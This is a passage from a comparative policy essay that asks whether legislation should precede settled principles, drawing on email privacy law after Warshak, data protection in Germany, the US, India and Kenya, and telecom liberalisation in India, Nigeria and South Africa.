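A court acted before Congress did. Federal prosecutors investigated Steven Warshak's herbal supplement company for fraud. They obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant and without telling him, according to *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010), a report by the privacy group EPIC. In *USA v. Harriet Warshak* (2010), an appeal that also involved his mother, the Sixth Circuit held that the seizure violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and that the Stored Communications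 Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such seizures. Welty noted at the time, in *Big News about Law Enforcement Access to Email*, that the Sixth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to answer the question.

The ruling did not help Warshak much. The judges let the prosecutors use the emails anyway because the agents had relied in good faith on the statute, so the outdated rule still harmed him even though the court found it unconstitutional.

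Sixth Circuit rulings bind federal courts in only four states, but large email providers began to demand warrants across the country. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat emails differently after 180 days. In 2016 the House passed the Email Privacy Act with no votes against it. Reason magazine reported that the act would require warrants for old messages too. The bill then stalled in the Senate, where, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2017), members proposed amendments that the coalition behind it would not support.

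The rule is still in the statute. In May 2026 two members of the House introduced the *Email Privacy Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would delete the words "one hundred and eighty days or less". The Senate version's last listed action was its referral to the Judiciary Committee on 1 June (BillTrack50, 2026). In a press release from Rep. Warren Davidson's office, *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden says that only an appeals court decision prevents the government from getting old emails without a warrant. The providers also insist on warrants, but they rely on the same decision.

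Dickinson could cite this history as support, because courts adapted a general principle from 1791 to email, while a specific rule from 1986 became outdated. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) also call the old rules "frozen in time", but they want Congress to replace them with a single warrant requirement rather than leave the matter to judges.

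But courts took 24 years to reach Warshak's emails, and they are generally slow. In four cases about new technology, Brookings found that the time from search to Supreme Court ruling was more than nine years for a thermal imager that police pointed at a house, more than six for a GPS tracker on a car, almost five for the contents of a mobile phone, and more than seven for phone location records. By the time the Supreme Court heard a fifth case, over a 2019 warrant to identify phones near a crime scene, the provider had redesigned its service and could no longer respond to such warrants as it had before.

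Americans also might not have been better off without the 1986 act. In the 1970s the Supreme Court had ruled that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for some records they hand to a bank or telephone company, so courts might well have left all stored email unprotected. The act at least required a warrant for recent messages, years before any appeals court did.

A short delay would not have helped either, because legislators who waited until 1990 would have learned almost nothing about webmail. In the two-period example, q was close to zero. The 180-day rule was a tolerable guess that later became a bad one, and a legislature can correct that kind of error only by revisiting the rule.

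Congress did amend the Stored Communications Act in 2018, but for a different purpose. Prosecutors wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company argued that an American warrant did not reach them. While the dispute was before the Supreme Court, Congress required providers to hand over data wherever they keep it. The Justice Department had an urgent case and the staff to press for a change, whereas email users had a court ruling that met most of their need, and few knew that the 180-day rule existed.

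## Data protection: statutes written before the principle was named

The 180-day rule on stored email is a single clause, and a whole field of law may develop differently. Data protection law governs how governments and companies handle information about people. It is a good test because West Germany passed data protection statutes before its legislators had written down what right those statutes protected. If early laws lock in a country's first guess, Germany should have been stuck with a narrow, technical idea of data protection. The United States instead began with a list of principles. India and Kenya legislated much later, with forty years of foreign practice to draw on.

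### Germany, 1970 to 1990

The state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in October 1970, when its government was moving public records onto computers. The act covered only public bodies. Officials had to keep files safe from people with no authority to see or change them, and citizens could have wrong entries corrected. Hesse also created an independent commissioner elected by the state parliament. Ulrich Seidel, a lawyer then arguing for a broader idea, thinks the act rested on an old understanding in which data protection meant protecting the data itself, for instance with backups. That is a little harsh, since a right of correction protects people, but Hesse's legislators had not stated any general right over personal information.

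The federal parliament went further in 1977 with an act that applied to companies as well as federal agencies and let them process personal data only if a law allowed it or the person consented. People could ask what an organisation held about them, though an agency could refuse on grounds such as public security. The act's declared purpose was to stop the misuse of data from harming interests that deserved protection, but parliament did not specify those interests. A 1971 report for the interior ministry, by a group of academics led by Wilhelm Steinmüller, had offered something clearer in the idea of a person's self-determination over information, but parliament did not use that phrase in the act.

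The West German government planned a census for April 1983 with more than 150 questions, according to *Privacy Law and History* (2013), published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Households would have to state their religious affiliation, their rent and how long they took to get to work. Officials could use the answers to correct local registers of residents, and could pass individual records, without names, to ministries and town councils. Citizens' groups called for a boycott, and two weeks before the census the Federal Constitutional Court suspended it.

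The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* starts from the constitution's protection of human dignity and of each person's free development. The judges observed that computers could store facts indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into a profile of a person who could neither check nor control it. People who suspect that the authorities record who attends a demonstration may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as the individual. The judges concluded that people must in principle be able to decide for themselves how others disclose and use their data, and called this the right to informational self-determination.

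The judges held that the right has limits, because information about a person also describes the society they share with others. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but only through a clear and proportionate statute with procedural safeguards. On that test they upheld the census questions, struck down the transfers of data to registers, ministries and councils, and let scientists keep receiving records without names or addresses. They also ordered further safeguards, and the government held the census in 1987 under a new act.

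Early statutes had made the judges' work easier. The judges took their definition of personal data from the 1977 act, and they had written statements from the federal data protection commissioner, the commissioners of seven states and a commission in an eighth. None of them would have held office if Germany had waited for a settled principle before legislating. Garnett's *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality* describes the judgment as giving a constitutional foundation to the legislation that had developed since 1970.

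But the statutes alone did not produce the right. In 1969, before any data protection act existed, the court had already warned that a state must not register and catalogue its citizens' whole personality. The question came back when people sued over the census.

Parliament took much longer to act than the court. Reed Smith's *The German Federal Data Protection Act* (2009), a law firm's summary, dates the first calls for amendment to just after the act passed. Draft bills appeared in the mid-1980s but lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. The substantial revision, in 1990, restated the act's purpose as protecting each person's right of personality and required public bodies to justify collecting data as well as storing it. Hesse had already rewritten its own act in 1986, placing the right to decide about one's data at the front.

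The first federal act could be corrected, but the correction came thirteen years after the act and seven years after the judges had explained what was missing. Part of Hesse's original design lasted even longer, and the state's commissioner supervised only public bodies until 2011, according to the City of Wiesbaden, the state capital.

### The United States wrote the principles first

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare asked a committee to study computerised records. Its members included computer scientists, managers, two state legislators and a trade union official. Most of them saw no urgent problem at the start, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The committee published its conclusions in 1973 as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*.

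The committee proposed five principles of fair information practice:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- They must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- They must be able to correct a record.
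- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The members wanted Congress to make these binding on every automated system that held personal data, in government and business, backed by criminal penalties and a right to sue.

Supporters of settling policy first would recognise the committee's reasoning. In *Safeguards for Privacy*, the chapter that defends the principles, the members concluded that people had to agree on what privacy meant for records before anyone could write good rules. They doubted that courts could do the job, because few victims could afford to sue and many would never learn that a record had caused their trouble. They also thought that a right to privacy would achieve little without a precise definition. Ten years later the German judges announced a general right, but they attached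 requirements that a statute could meet or fail.

Congress acted within eighteen months but adopted less than the committee had asked for. According to *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the Senate's bill would have created an independent privacy commission that could investigate complaints and issue subpoenas. The Privacy Act that President Ford signed on December 31, 1974, created no such body. It covered only federal agencies and set up a temporary commission to study whether the same rules should apply to anyone else.

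That commission examined the new act closely, serving as an early form of review clause. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *The Relationship Between Citizen and Government* (1977) called the act a large step forward that had brought the public fewer benefits than people expected, and rated agencies' compliance "neither deplorable nor exemplary".

The commissioners' sharpest criticism was of the act's definition of a "system of records", which protects a record only if the agency retrieves it by a person's name, number or other identifier. An agency that finds people by their characteristics avoids the act's duties. The commissioners gave the example of a computer search for every blonde woman who ran a federal commission. They warned that new technology would make such searches common and urged Congress to abandon the definition. Congress received this advice from its own reviewers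 three years after passing the act, but has left the definition unchanged for half a century.

The commissioners also compared the act's forecast costs with its actual costs. The government's budget office had expected the act to cost $200 million to $300 million a year, plus $100 million to set up. It later reported that agencies had spent about $29 million on preparation and $37 million in the first year of operation. The forecast for running costs was five to eight times the actual figure. Such estimates often come from the organisations that will have to comply, so a high estimate is not necessarily a good reason to delay a law.

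The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) advised against extending the Privacy Act to the private sector and preferred specific rules for banks, insurers, employers and others. The commissioners thought customers and lawsuits would discipline companies better than they disciplined agencies, and they feared that one law for all records would let the government monitor information throughout society. In the introduction, they were still looking for a national policy after what they called almost a decade of effort. Congress did not enact their recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

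Congress has since passed privacy laws one subject at a time. It protected video rental records in 1988, soon after a newspaper printed a list of films that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. Laws on children's websites, health records and banks followed in the 1990s. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, asked for a general law on online privacy, but Congress did not pass one. California passed its own consumer privacy act in 2018, and about twenty states now have something similar, but companies are still not subject to a general federal privacy statute.

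The United States had written principles, a consultation with over 100 witnesses and a formal review, yet it has less general data protection than Germany, which began with a statute that did not state the principle behind it. The American principles lacked the agreement needed for legislation because Congress did not accept that they should bind business.

### Did the 1973 principles lock privacy law in?

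Some American scholars think the principles have done lasting damage abroad as well as at home. In *Kafka in the Age of AI* (2024), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog trace today's laws to a model that tries to protect people by giving them control over their data. They count the 1973 report among its influential statements. Under that model, a company publishes a privacy notice and asks for consent, and the user can see, correct or delete the data.

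Solove and Hartzog think the notice-and-choice model cannot work, however honest the companies are. Nobody has time to read the notices of every service they use or enough knowledge to judge the risks, and people readily click "accept". A study by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen found that when something then goes wrong, users tend to blame themselves. Solove and Hartzog would put duties on organisations that apply whatever users have agreed to, as food safety law does with restaurants. Hartzog gave the US Senate the same advice, testifying that notice and choice had failed.

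If critics are right that the model is bad, its survival is evidence of lock-in. Law professor Ari Waldman observes in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* that policymakers seem "stuck on" a single model, even in states that agree about little else. In *Privacy's Rights Trap*, Waldman argues that legislators who have granted individual rights feel they have dealt with privacy, so those rights crowd out stronger reform. Hartzog and Richards (2021), in *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Comprehensive Privacy Law*, warned that Congress was likely to entrench a weak copy of European law that addresses the problems of the 1970s.

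The 1973 text does not support all of this. The committee quoted several definitions of privacy as individual control and rejected them as one-sided, because a bank and its customer both have an interest in the customer's record. It proposed "mutuality" instead, meaning neither party should decide alone. Its fifth principle, on reliable data and precautions against misuse, binds an organisation whether or not anyone consents.

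Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, agrees that notice and choice do not work but dates the mistake to the 1990s and 2000s, when regulators and legislators reduced the principles to procedure. Cate finds that the principles of the 1970s and early 1980s were broad and included both limits on what organisations could do and procedures for individuals. The FTC's 1998 restatement, *Fair Information Practice Principles*, lists notice first and choice second, ahead of access and security.

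Privacy notices became central because the FTC could police them. It had no general privacy statute to enforce, but it did have an old power to punish deceptive business practices, and a company that publishes a privacy notice and then breaks it has arguably deceived its customers. On this account, American privacy law got stuck on notices partly because Congress had passed no general privacy statute, which is the opposite of what people who fear early legislation would predict.

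This reply works less well for Europe, which had binding law throughout. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), passed in 2016, mentions consent 72 times, by a count that Solove and Hartzog cite. But consent is only one of six grounds on which an organisation may process data. Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that the GDPR also requires organisations to justify what they collect and assess risks, but they consider those duties too vague to be effective. Margot Kaminski's *The Case for Data Privacy Rights* defends individual rights as necessary though insufficient, since they express the idea of dignity behind privacy law and help the rest of the system function. Solove's *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* also supports keeping them, so the two sides differ about how much rights can achieve.

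A vocabulary did get locked in. The 1973 list shaped the guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980, and legislators around the world built on those, although neither document was binding. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, finds that international policy has converged on the same core since the late 1970s. A short list of principles that other governments copy may be harder to correct than an act, because no parliament can repeal it. Supporters of settling policy first often argue the opposite, that a policy is safer than a statute because a government can easily correct it.

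### India: a right, a committee and a ten-year wait

India's government once argued in court that its citizens had no constitutional right to privacy. It was defending Aadhaar, a scheme that gives residents a twelve-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans, against a petition by a retired judge, K.S. Puttaswamy. Rulings from 1954 and 1962 supported its argument. In August 2017 nine Supreme Court judges unanimously set those rulings aside and held that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may limit only through a law with a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

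A few weeks earlier the government had appointed an expert committee under another retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna. The committee published a white paper, held public meetings in several cities, and reported in July 2018 with a draft bill. Its members accepted that online consent largely fails in practice. They proposed to treat companies as fiduciaries, with duties much like a trustee's to the people whose data they hold. They also wanted security agencies to collect data only under an act of parliament, and only as far as was necessary and proportionate.

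India nearly followed the sequence that supporters of settling policy first recommend: a right in general terms, then a considered policy, then a bill based on that policy. The government accepted much of the bill's structure but rejected the limits on itself. Its 2019 bill let ministers exempt any state agency by order, a change Srikrishna publicly criticised. A parliamentary committee spent two years on the bill and proposed 81 amendments, and the government then withdrew it. A shorter bill, which kept the power to exempt agencies, passed both houses within a week of its introduction in August 2023.

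Six years of deliberation had not settled the hardest question, how far the state should be subject to its own law. The government never agreed to the policy set out in the Srikrishna report, and ministers decided the question when they drafted the clause.

India's long wait did not free it from the model of the 1970s either. Under the 2023 act, a company needs a person's consent except for a list of permitted uses, such as medical emergencies and state benefits. European companies can often rely instead on their own legitimate interests, so consent matters more in India than in the EU. India's legislators chose this approach even though the country's own experts had explained what was wrong with consent, so they did not learn from the delay in the way supporters of waiting expect.

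The act also needed rules before it could work. The government issued them in November 2025 and gave companies eighteen months to prepare, so the main duties begin in May 2027, almost ten years after the Supreme Court's ruling.

### Kenya: an act, and an identity programme already running

Kenya's 2010 constitution protects privacy, including against officials who demand personal information without good reason. Bills to spell out that right had stalled for years. In 2018 two efforts ran side by side, much as they did over AI in 2026. Gideon Moi, who chaired the Senate's ICT committee, sponsored a data protection bill, and a ministry task force published a draft policy and its own draft bill. Parliament passed the government's version, which borrowed heavily from the GDPR, and the president signed it in November 2019, fifteen months after the draft came out.

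Meanwhile the government had begun a far bigger project, a single national database that would give each person in it a number called the Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number"). Parliament had provided for the database late in 2018 by amending the law on registering persons, through an act that made small changes to many statutes. The amendment allowed the state to collect DNA and the satellite coordinates of people's homes. Officials registered more than 36 million people in the spring of 2019, before Kenya had a data protection act.

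The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members often struggle to get identity papers, challenged the scheme along with two human rights bodies. In January 2020 three High Court judges ruled that collecting DNA and home coordinates was unconstitutional. They allowed the rest to go ahead on the condition that the government first put an adequate legal framework in place. The Data Protection Act had come into force during the case, but it had no commissioner or regulations yet, and the judges did not think the Act protected people without them.

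The government issued regulations, appointed a commissioner and started to distribute cards in November 2020. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates over the constitution, went back to court. Section 31 of the act requires a risk assessment before anyone processes data in a way likely to endanger people's rights, and the government had not carried one out. The government argued that the act did not apply because officials had collected the data before the act existed. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah disagreed. He read the act as giving effect to a constitutional right that dated from 2010, so section 31 applied to the earlier collection too. He declared the distribution of cards invalid and ordered an assessment.

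The American courts that considered environmental impact statements treated the duty to assess as paperwork, but a Kenyan judge used such a duty to stop a national programme. The ruling did not decide whether Kenya should have a central biometric database, and an agency that completes an assessment can still build one. William Ruto's government dropped the Huduma Namba after the 2022 election and introduced a similar scheme, Maisha Namba. The High Court suspended that scheme for a time in another case about a missing assessment.

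### Order, lock-in and the price of delay

| Country | General right or principles first written down | First general statute covering companies |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1983, by the Constitutional Court | 1977 |
| United States | 1973, by an advisory committee | None at federal level |
| India | 2017, by the Supreme Court | 2023, with the main duties due in 2027 |
| Kenya | 2010, in the constitution | 2019 |

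Whether these countries passed a statute or named the principle first explains little about how well they ended up protecting data. Four cases cannot prove much, and the countries differ in other ways, above all in how willing their judges are to enforce a constitutional right. Still, the German sequence is a counterexample to the claim that a statute cannot work until a government has settled its values.

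The details were the most persistent parts of these statutes. Germany could replace the stated purpose of its act, while Hesse's division between public and private bodies lasted four decades and the American definition of a system of records has never changed. This fits Freitas-Groff's view that policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. It also suggests that vague aims are less of a danger for drafters than a precise definition tied to how computers work at the time.

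In Germany, India and Kenya, judges had to rule on privacy because the state tried to collect information from almost everyone at once, and people with a constitutional right to invoke challenged it in court. The data protection statutes did not force these rulings. A census or identity scheme gives millions of people the same grievance at the same time. Companies collect data gradually and in different ways, which may be one reason American law, with no general data protection statute and a constitution that mainly restrains government, never had a comparable moment.

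The two identity schemes allow a rough comparison of the effects of delay. Aadhaar began enrolling people in 2010 and had no statute of its own until 2016, by which time about a billion people were in the database. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2018, most of the judges upheld the scheme, though they stopped private companies from demanding the number. Hundreds of millions of welfare payments depended on it by then. In Kenya the general data protection act arrived about six months after the mass registration, before the cards had reached most people, and the judge could still halt the distribution without cutting anyone off from food or a pension. Collingridge's point that control gets harder with time fits both cases. The Kenyan act was largely copied from foreign law, and its regulator did not exist for the first year, but it was in force while the scheme was still easy to stop.

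## Telecommunications: when national policy came before the regulator

Germany passed data protection statutes before anyone had stated the principle behind them, but some countries reformed their telephone systems in the opposite order, with policy first. In most of the world a state monopoly ran the telephones until the 1980s or 1990s, when governments began to let private companies in. India announced this change as a national policy and created a regulator three years later, so its experience shows what a policy can do without a new statute or an agency.

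### India opens the market by policy

In its National Telecom Policy of May 1994, India's government promised a telephone to anyone who asked for one and coverage of every village by 1997. It invited private companies into the sector because the state could not pay for all this alone.

Ministers could license new operators without a new law. Under the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 the central government had the exclusive right to run telegraphs, which by then included telephones, and could license others for whatever payment it thought fit. But the act gave no guidance on how to choose among applicants, and the Department of Telecommunications, which would award the licences, also ran most of the telephone network the newcomers would compete with.

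In January 1995 the department invited bids for landline service in about twenty regions, known as circles. A group led by the Indian company HFCL made the highest offer in nine of them. Outlook's *Crossed Wires* put the total at 850 billion rupees, about $26 billion at the time, and reported that the company had not worked out how to raise the money. HFCL's own net worth was about 620 million rupees.

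The policy had not settled how much revenue India should give up for competition and security, so the committee of civil servants evaluating the bids had to decide after seeing who had bid what. Accepting all nine offers would have promised the state the most money, but one group would have built more than three quarters of the new private lines. The officials also worried about relying on a single foreign partner in a sector that mattered to national security. They recommended that no bidder receive more than three of the larger circles, and the government agreed.

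Opponents of private telephone services challenged the scheme in India's Supreme Court, which dismissed their petitions in *Delhi Science Forum & Ors vs Union Of India & Anr* (Singh, 1996). The court treated Parliament as having approved the policy, because the government had laid it before the house, and left the policy's merits to politicians. It also called a regulator with proper powers "essential" in a market with several operators. The government had created one by emergency ordinance only after the hearings ended.

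In December 1996, a member of India's upper house complained that three rounds of bidding had produced no signed landline licences and no fees (Rajya Sabha, 1996). Eight licence areas had attracted no bids. Mobile telephony went better, and companies were already running networks in the big cities.

### A regulator that could only recommend

Creating a permanent regulator took three unsuccessful bills, two ordinances and a fourth bill, which Parliament enacted in 1997. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) opened early that year, almost three years after the national policy.

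Within months, TRAI was in a dispute with the department. The government had amended the licence of MTNL, its telephone company in Delhi and Mumbai, so that MTNL could sell mobile service there. The private mobile operators objected that the government had not first asked TRAI, whose functions under the 1997 act included recommending when a new operator should enter the market. TRAI agreed and declared the change illegal.

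The government appealed, and the Delhi High Court overturned the decision in *Union Of India vs Telecom Regulatory* (Mehra, 1998). The judge reasoned that a recommendation is advice, which the recipient may ignore. Parliament had passed the 1997 act without amending the 1885 act, so the power to license still belonged wholly to the government. TRAI could give orders to the department as a telephone company but not as the authority that licensed its rivals.

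The ruling also undid TRAI orders that had nothing to do with MTNL. According to the Indian economics site MacroScan, private operators had persuaded TRAI to suspend penalties the department had imposed on them for breaking licence conditions, and those suspensions now lapsed. In January 2000 the same court held that TRAI could not decide how companies should share the revenue from calls between their networks. That decision struck down a scheme under which the caller paid for calls to a mobile phone.

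A better policy text would probably not have given India's regulator stronger powers, though supporters of settling policy first could blame the 1994 policy for not specifying them. The judges in 1998 were interpreting two statutes, and a sentence in the policy promising a strong regulator would hardly have changed the meaning of "recommend" in an act. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill had also accepted that the government would keep its licensing power.

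### Fees, arrears and a second policy

The operators' money problems were more urgent. They had promised fixed annual fees based on revenue forecasts that turned out far too high. Six mobile operators were in default by early 1997 and eight by 1998, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Licensing Framework for Telecom*, and an official inquiry found thirteen companies running at a loss.

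In its second policy, the Department of Telecommunications' *New Telecom Policy, 1999* (1999), the government admitted that private entry had been slower than planned and that just over half of India's 600,000 villages had a telephone. Private landline service had started in only two of the six circles with licences. The public network, however, had added 8.7 million lines against a target of 7.5 million.

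The main repair was to replace the fixed fees, from August 1999, with an entry fee and a percentage of each operator's revenue, provisionally 15%. The government later set the share at 12%, 10% or 8%, depending on the circle. According to a ministerial answer in the Lok Sabha's *Licence Fee* (2003), on the day before the change mobile operators owed 17.7 billion rupees in overdue fees and landline operators owed 1.6 billion, together about $450 million. One company owed almost 3 billion for Punjab alone, while a few owed nothing.

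People still argue about whether this was a rescue or a gift. The junior communications minister, Milind Deora, told parliament that the operators paid 148.3 billion rupees instead of the 583.5 billion they would have paid under the fixed fees, a loss of about 435 billion (*Moving from fixed licences to revenue sharing*). In 2013 a parliamentary committee put the loss at 421 billion (PRS Legislative Research, *Allocation and pricing of telecom licences and spectrum*), although 11 of its 30 members voted against the report.

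Both figures overstate what the state lost, because they depend on companies paying fees that many had already failed to pay. India's mobile subscribers also rose from just over a million in early 1999 to about 82 million by 2006, according to *Report No.9 of 2006 (Non Tax Receipts)* (2006) by CAG, the state auditor. Cheaper handsets and new competitors account for part of that growth. The stronger complaint is that the process was unfair to a company that bid what it could afford in 1995 and lost to rivals whose fees the government later cut.

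The 1999 policy could change the fees, because the licences were the government's own contracts, but it could not fix TRAI's powers. The government promised to "invariably seek" TRAI's advice before issuing new licences, but noted in the same document that no statute required it to. Parliament imposed that duty in 2000, though the government could still reject the advice. The amending act also let TRAI set the rules for connecting networks, regardless of the terms in older licences, and created a separate tribunal for disputes, including those with the government as licensor.

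The new licences caused a dispute that lasted a generation, because they based the operators' payments on "adjusted gross revenue" and the companies soon disagreed with the government about which income counted. The tribunal, TDSAT (2015), traced the dispute to the 1999 package. In 2019 the Supreme Court sided with the government, and the companies faced enormous back payments. The Free Press Journal's *Vodafone gets Rs 23,649 crore relief on AGR dues* (2026) reports that Vodafone Idea still owed 640 billion rupees at the end of 2025, after officials had cut the bill from 877 billion. The definition was in a contract drawn up under a policy, with no act of parliament behind it, but it was still very hard to undo.

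### Nigeria: an agency waiting for a policy

Nigeria created its telecommunications regulator before it approved a national policy. In 1992 its military government issued a decree establishing the Nigerian Communications Commission, which opened the following year. The commission licensed some small private operators, but the state company NITEL still dominated the market. At the end of the decade Nigeria had about one telephone line for every 440 people. The government approved a telecommunications policy in 1998, but the next government found it out of date a year later.

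The elected government that took office in Nigeria in 1999 replaced the earlier telecommunications policy with the National Telecommunications Policy of 2000, which called for full competition and placed every operator under the Nigerian Communications Commission. In January 2001 the commission auctioned mobile licences for $285 million each. In 2003, when millions of Nigerians already had mobile phones, parliament passed the Nigerian Communications Act, which gave the commission much wider statutory powers.

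Nigeria's existing agency affected how its auction worked. In India, the department that ran the tender also ran the bidders' main competitor, and bidders could win by promising to pay over many years. Nigeria's winners had to pay in full within weeks. One missed the deadline and lost both the licence and its deposit, so Nigeria learned in a month, rather than four years, that a bid was unaffordable.

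The Nigerian Communications Commission's *Policy Proposals for the Review of the National Telecommunications Policy 2000* (2026) credits the policy with opening the way for mobile telephony and the 2003 act. The commission is judging its own record, and mobile phones spread quickly across most of Africa in those years, under both good and bad policies. Even so, the sequence suggests that the decree alone did little, since for seven years Nigeria had a regulator while its governments did not want the competition it was supposed to regulate.

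The 2003 act, passed after one national policy, also changed how Nigeria makes later ones. Section 24 requires the minister to have the commission consult the public before writing or revising the national policy. Kenya's ministry consulted the public on AI under a general constitutional duty of participation, whereas a Nigerian minister who skipped consultation would be breaking a specific provision.

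That next policy has taken a long time. In 2000 the government undertook to review the current one "from time to time" but named no date. The commission opened its consultation in February 2026, with fifteen proposals and a thirty-day deadline. In May, TechCabal's *Nigeria reviews 26-year telecom policy as networks face mounting pressure* (2026) reported that officials expected to finish by the end of the year and also wanted to update the act. The current policy still has a target of 1.2 million mobile lines, though the country now has 177 million subscriptions. It also has a chapter on privatising NITEL, a process the government completed long ago.

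Ministers could have rewritten the policy in any year without a vote in parliament, but it still became outdated. Nobody had much reason to revise it, perhaps because operators and officials were by then following the act. Ernest Ndukwe, who led the commission in the 2000s and now chairs the mobile operator MTN Nigeria, does not want the new text to be "too prescriptive on technology because technology changes so quickly".

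### South Africa: a consensus that lasted until the bill

South Africa came closest to the textbook order. After the first democratic election in 1994, the government brought together unions, business, the state company Telkom and civic groups. It published a consultation paper in 1995 and a white paper in 1996. The minister's foreword to the *White Paper on Telecommunications Policy* describes an extensive consultation and leaves parliament to complete it. This policy was more fully settled than Kenya's AI policy, which allowed two weeks for comment, in that the main parties had accepted it.

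Under the agreed compromise, Telkom would keep its monopoly for a limited period so that it could extend the network to black townships and rural areas, which apartheid governments had neglected. The government would then open the market in stages on a published timetable, under an independent regulator.

The South African government's *Telecommunications Act, 1996* (1996) followed in November. Parliament kept the goal of universal service and created an agency to pursue it. According to the Staatskoerant (2014), the government gazette, the white paper had also tried to balance affordable prices against the cost of building the network. The act left the regulator to strike that balance when it controlled Telkom's prices.

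South Africa's act dropped the timetable, however, and let the minister decide when to allow competition. It established an "independent" regulator, but the minister would approve the regulator's regulations and award the most important licences after hearing its advice. India's government had similar power over TRAI, but that power came from an old statute that nobody had amended, whereas South Africa's drafters wrote it into the act.

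The main reason was that the government wanted a high price for a stake in Telkom. Pallo Jordan, the minister who had overseen the consultation, left the post in the spring of 1996, and his successor, Jay Naidoo, wanted a foreign investor for the company. An investor would pay more for a longer monopoly, so a timetable fixed in law would have weakened the government's bargaining position. In 1997 an American company and a Malaysian one bought 30% of Telkom for about $1.26 billion, and Telkom received five years of exclusivity, with a possible sixth, in return for connecting millions of new lines. Telkom built lines quickly, but it raised the price of local calls and later cut off many of the new customers because they couldn't pay. A second national landline company did not open until 2006.

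Naidoo's choice was defensible, since the money and the building targets served the white paper's first aim. But the government made it while drafting the bill and negotiating the sale, after the public consultation had ended. This counts against the argument that broad agreement protects a policy better than legal force does. The parties had agreed, yet a new minister and a prospective sale were enough to change the compromise within a year. A timetable in the act would at least have forced Naidoo to ask parliament for the change.

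### Wallsten on regulators and privatisation

Evidence from three countries can suggest how sequence matters, but it can't measure the effect. The economist Scott Wallsten tried to measure it for the World Bank in 2002. In the early 1990s, many Western advisers told governments to sell state companies quickly and let institutions develop afterwards. Wallsten explains in *Does sequencing matter?* that opinion had since moved towards building the institutions first, with little evidence either way.

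Wallsten (2003), in *Of Carts and Horses*, used data on telephone companies around the world from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s to compare countries that had set up a separate regulator before privatising with those that had not. The countries that set up a regulator first had more investment in telecommunications, more landlines per person and more mobile subscribers. Investors also paid more for the telephone companies in those countries. A plausible explanation is that buyers bid less when they don't know who will set prices, or how.

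An earlier paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999), had similar findings. It compared each of 30 African and Latin American countries with itself from 1984 to 1997, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography. Competition from mobile operators was associated with more lines and cheaper local calls. Privatisation alone was associated with fewer lines, but privatisation combined with an independent regulator was associated with greater capacity to connect customers.

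These are correlations. Governments choose when to create a regulator, and one that does so early may also have better courts, steadier finances or a finance minister whom investors trust, any of which could raise investment on its own. Comparing each country with itself over time doesn't remove the problem, because a new reforming government can bring in both the regulator and the investors in the same year. Gasmi and Recuero Virto, in *The determinants and impact of telecommunications reforms in developing countries*, studied 86 countries partly to find out what leads governments to reform, a question to ask before crediting the order of the reforms.

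The date of a regulator's creation is also a crude measure. TRAI existed from 1997, but until 2000 the government could license new operators without asking its advice, and TRAI could not set the terms on which companies shared revenue. The title of South Africa's act described its regulator as independent, but the sections on licences gave it much less independence.

The larger limit for the argument about AI is that Wallsten studied when countries created regulators, not when they chose their values. A country could have a regulator before privatisation without having decided whether cheap rural calls mattered more than sale proceeds, as was roughly the case in Nigeria in the 1990s. The results support having a competent agency in place before companies arrive, which a legislature can arrange by statute with or without an agreed policy. They don't support making Kenya wait for its policy.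 Nor do they support the Senate passing Nyamu's bill unchanged, since that bill would leave many powers with the minister.

### An American definition and the fight over net neutrality

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has regulated telephone service in the United States since 1934. In 1996 Congress rewrote its powers in the Telecommunications Act, which passed 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate. The act distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service carries what customers send, unchanged, between points they choose. Its provider is a common carrier, which must serve everyone at reasonable prices and may not unreasonably discriminate. An information service lets customers store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has much less power over it.

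The distinction came from FCC rules of 1980 and suited the internet of the mid-1990s well. People dialed in to a provider such as AOL. The telephone company supplied the line, a telecommunications service, and AOL supplied email and web access, an information service. Broadband merged the two because one cable company sold both the line and internet access.

Congress had not said which kind of service broadband was, and the answer decided the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or charge extra for particular websites. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld this because the statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. When the FCC later ordered Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing traffic, it relied partly on the goals for the internet that Congress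 had declared in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a declaration of policy gives an agency no power. In 2014 the same court struck down the FCC's next attempt because its rules treated providers as common carriers while the FCC still classified broadband as an information service.

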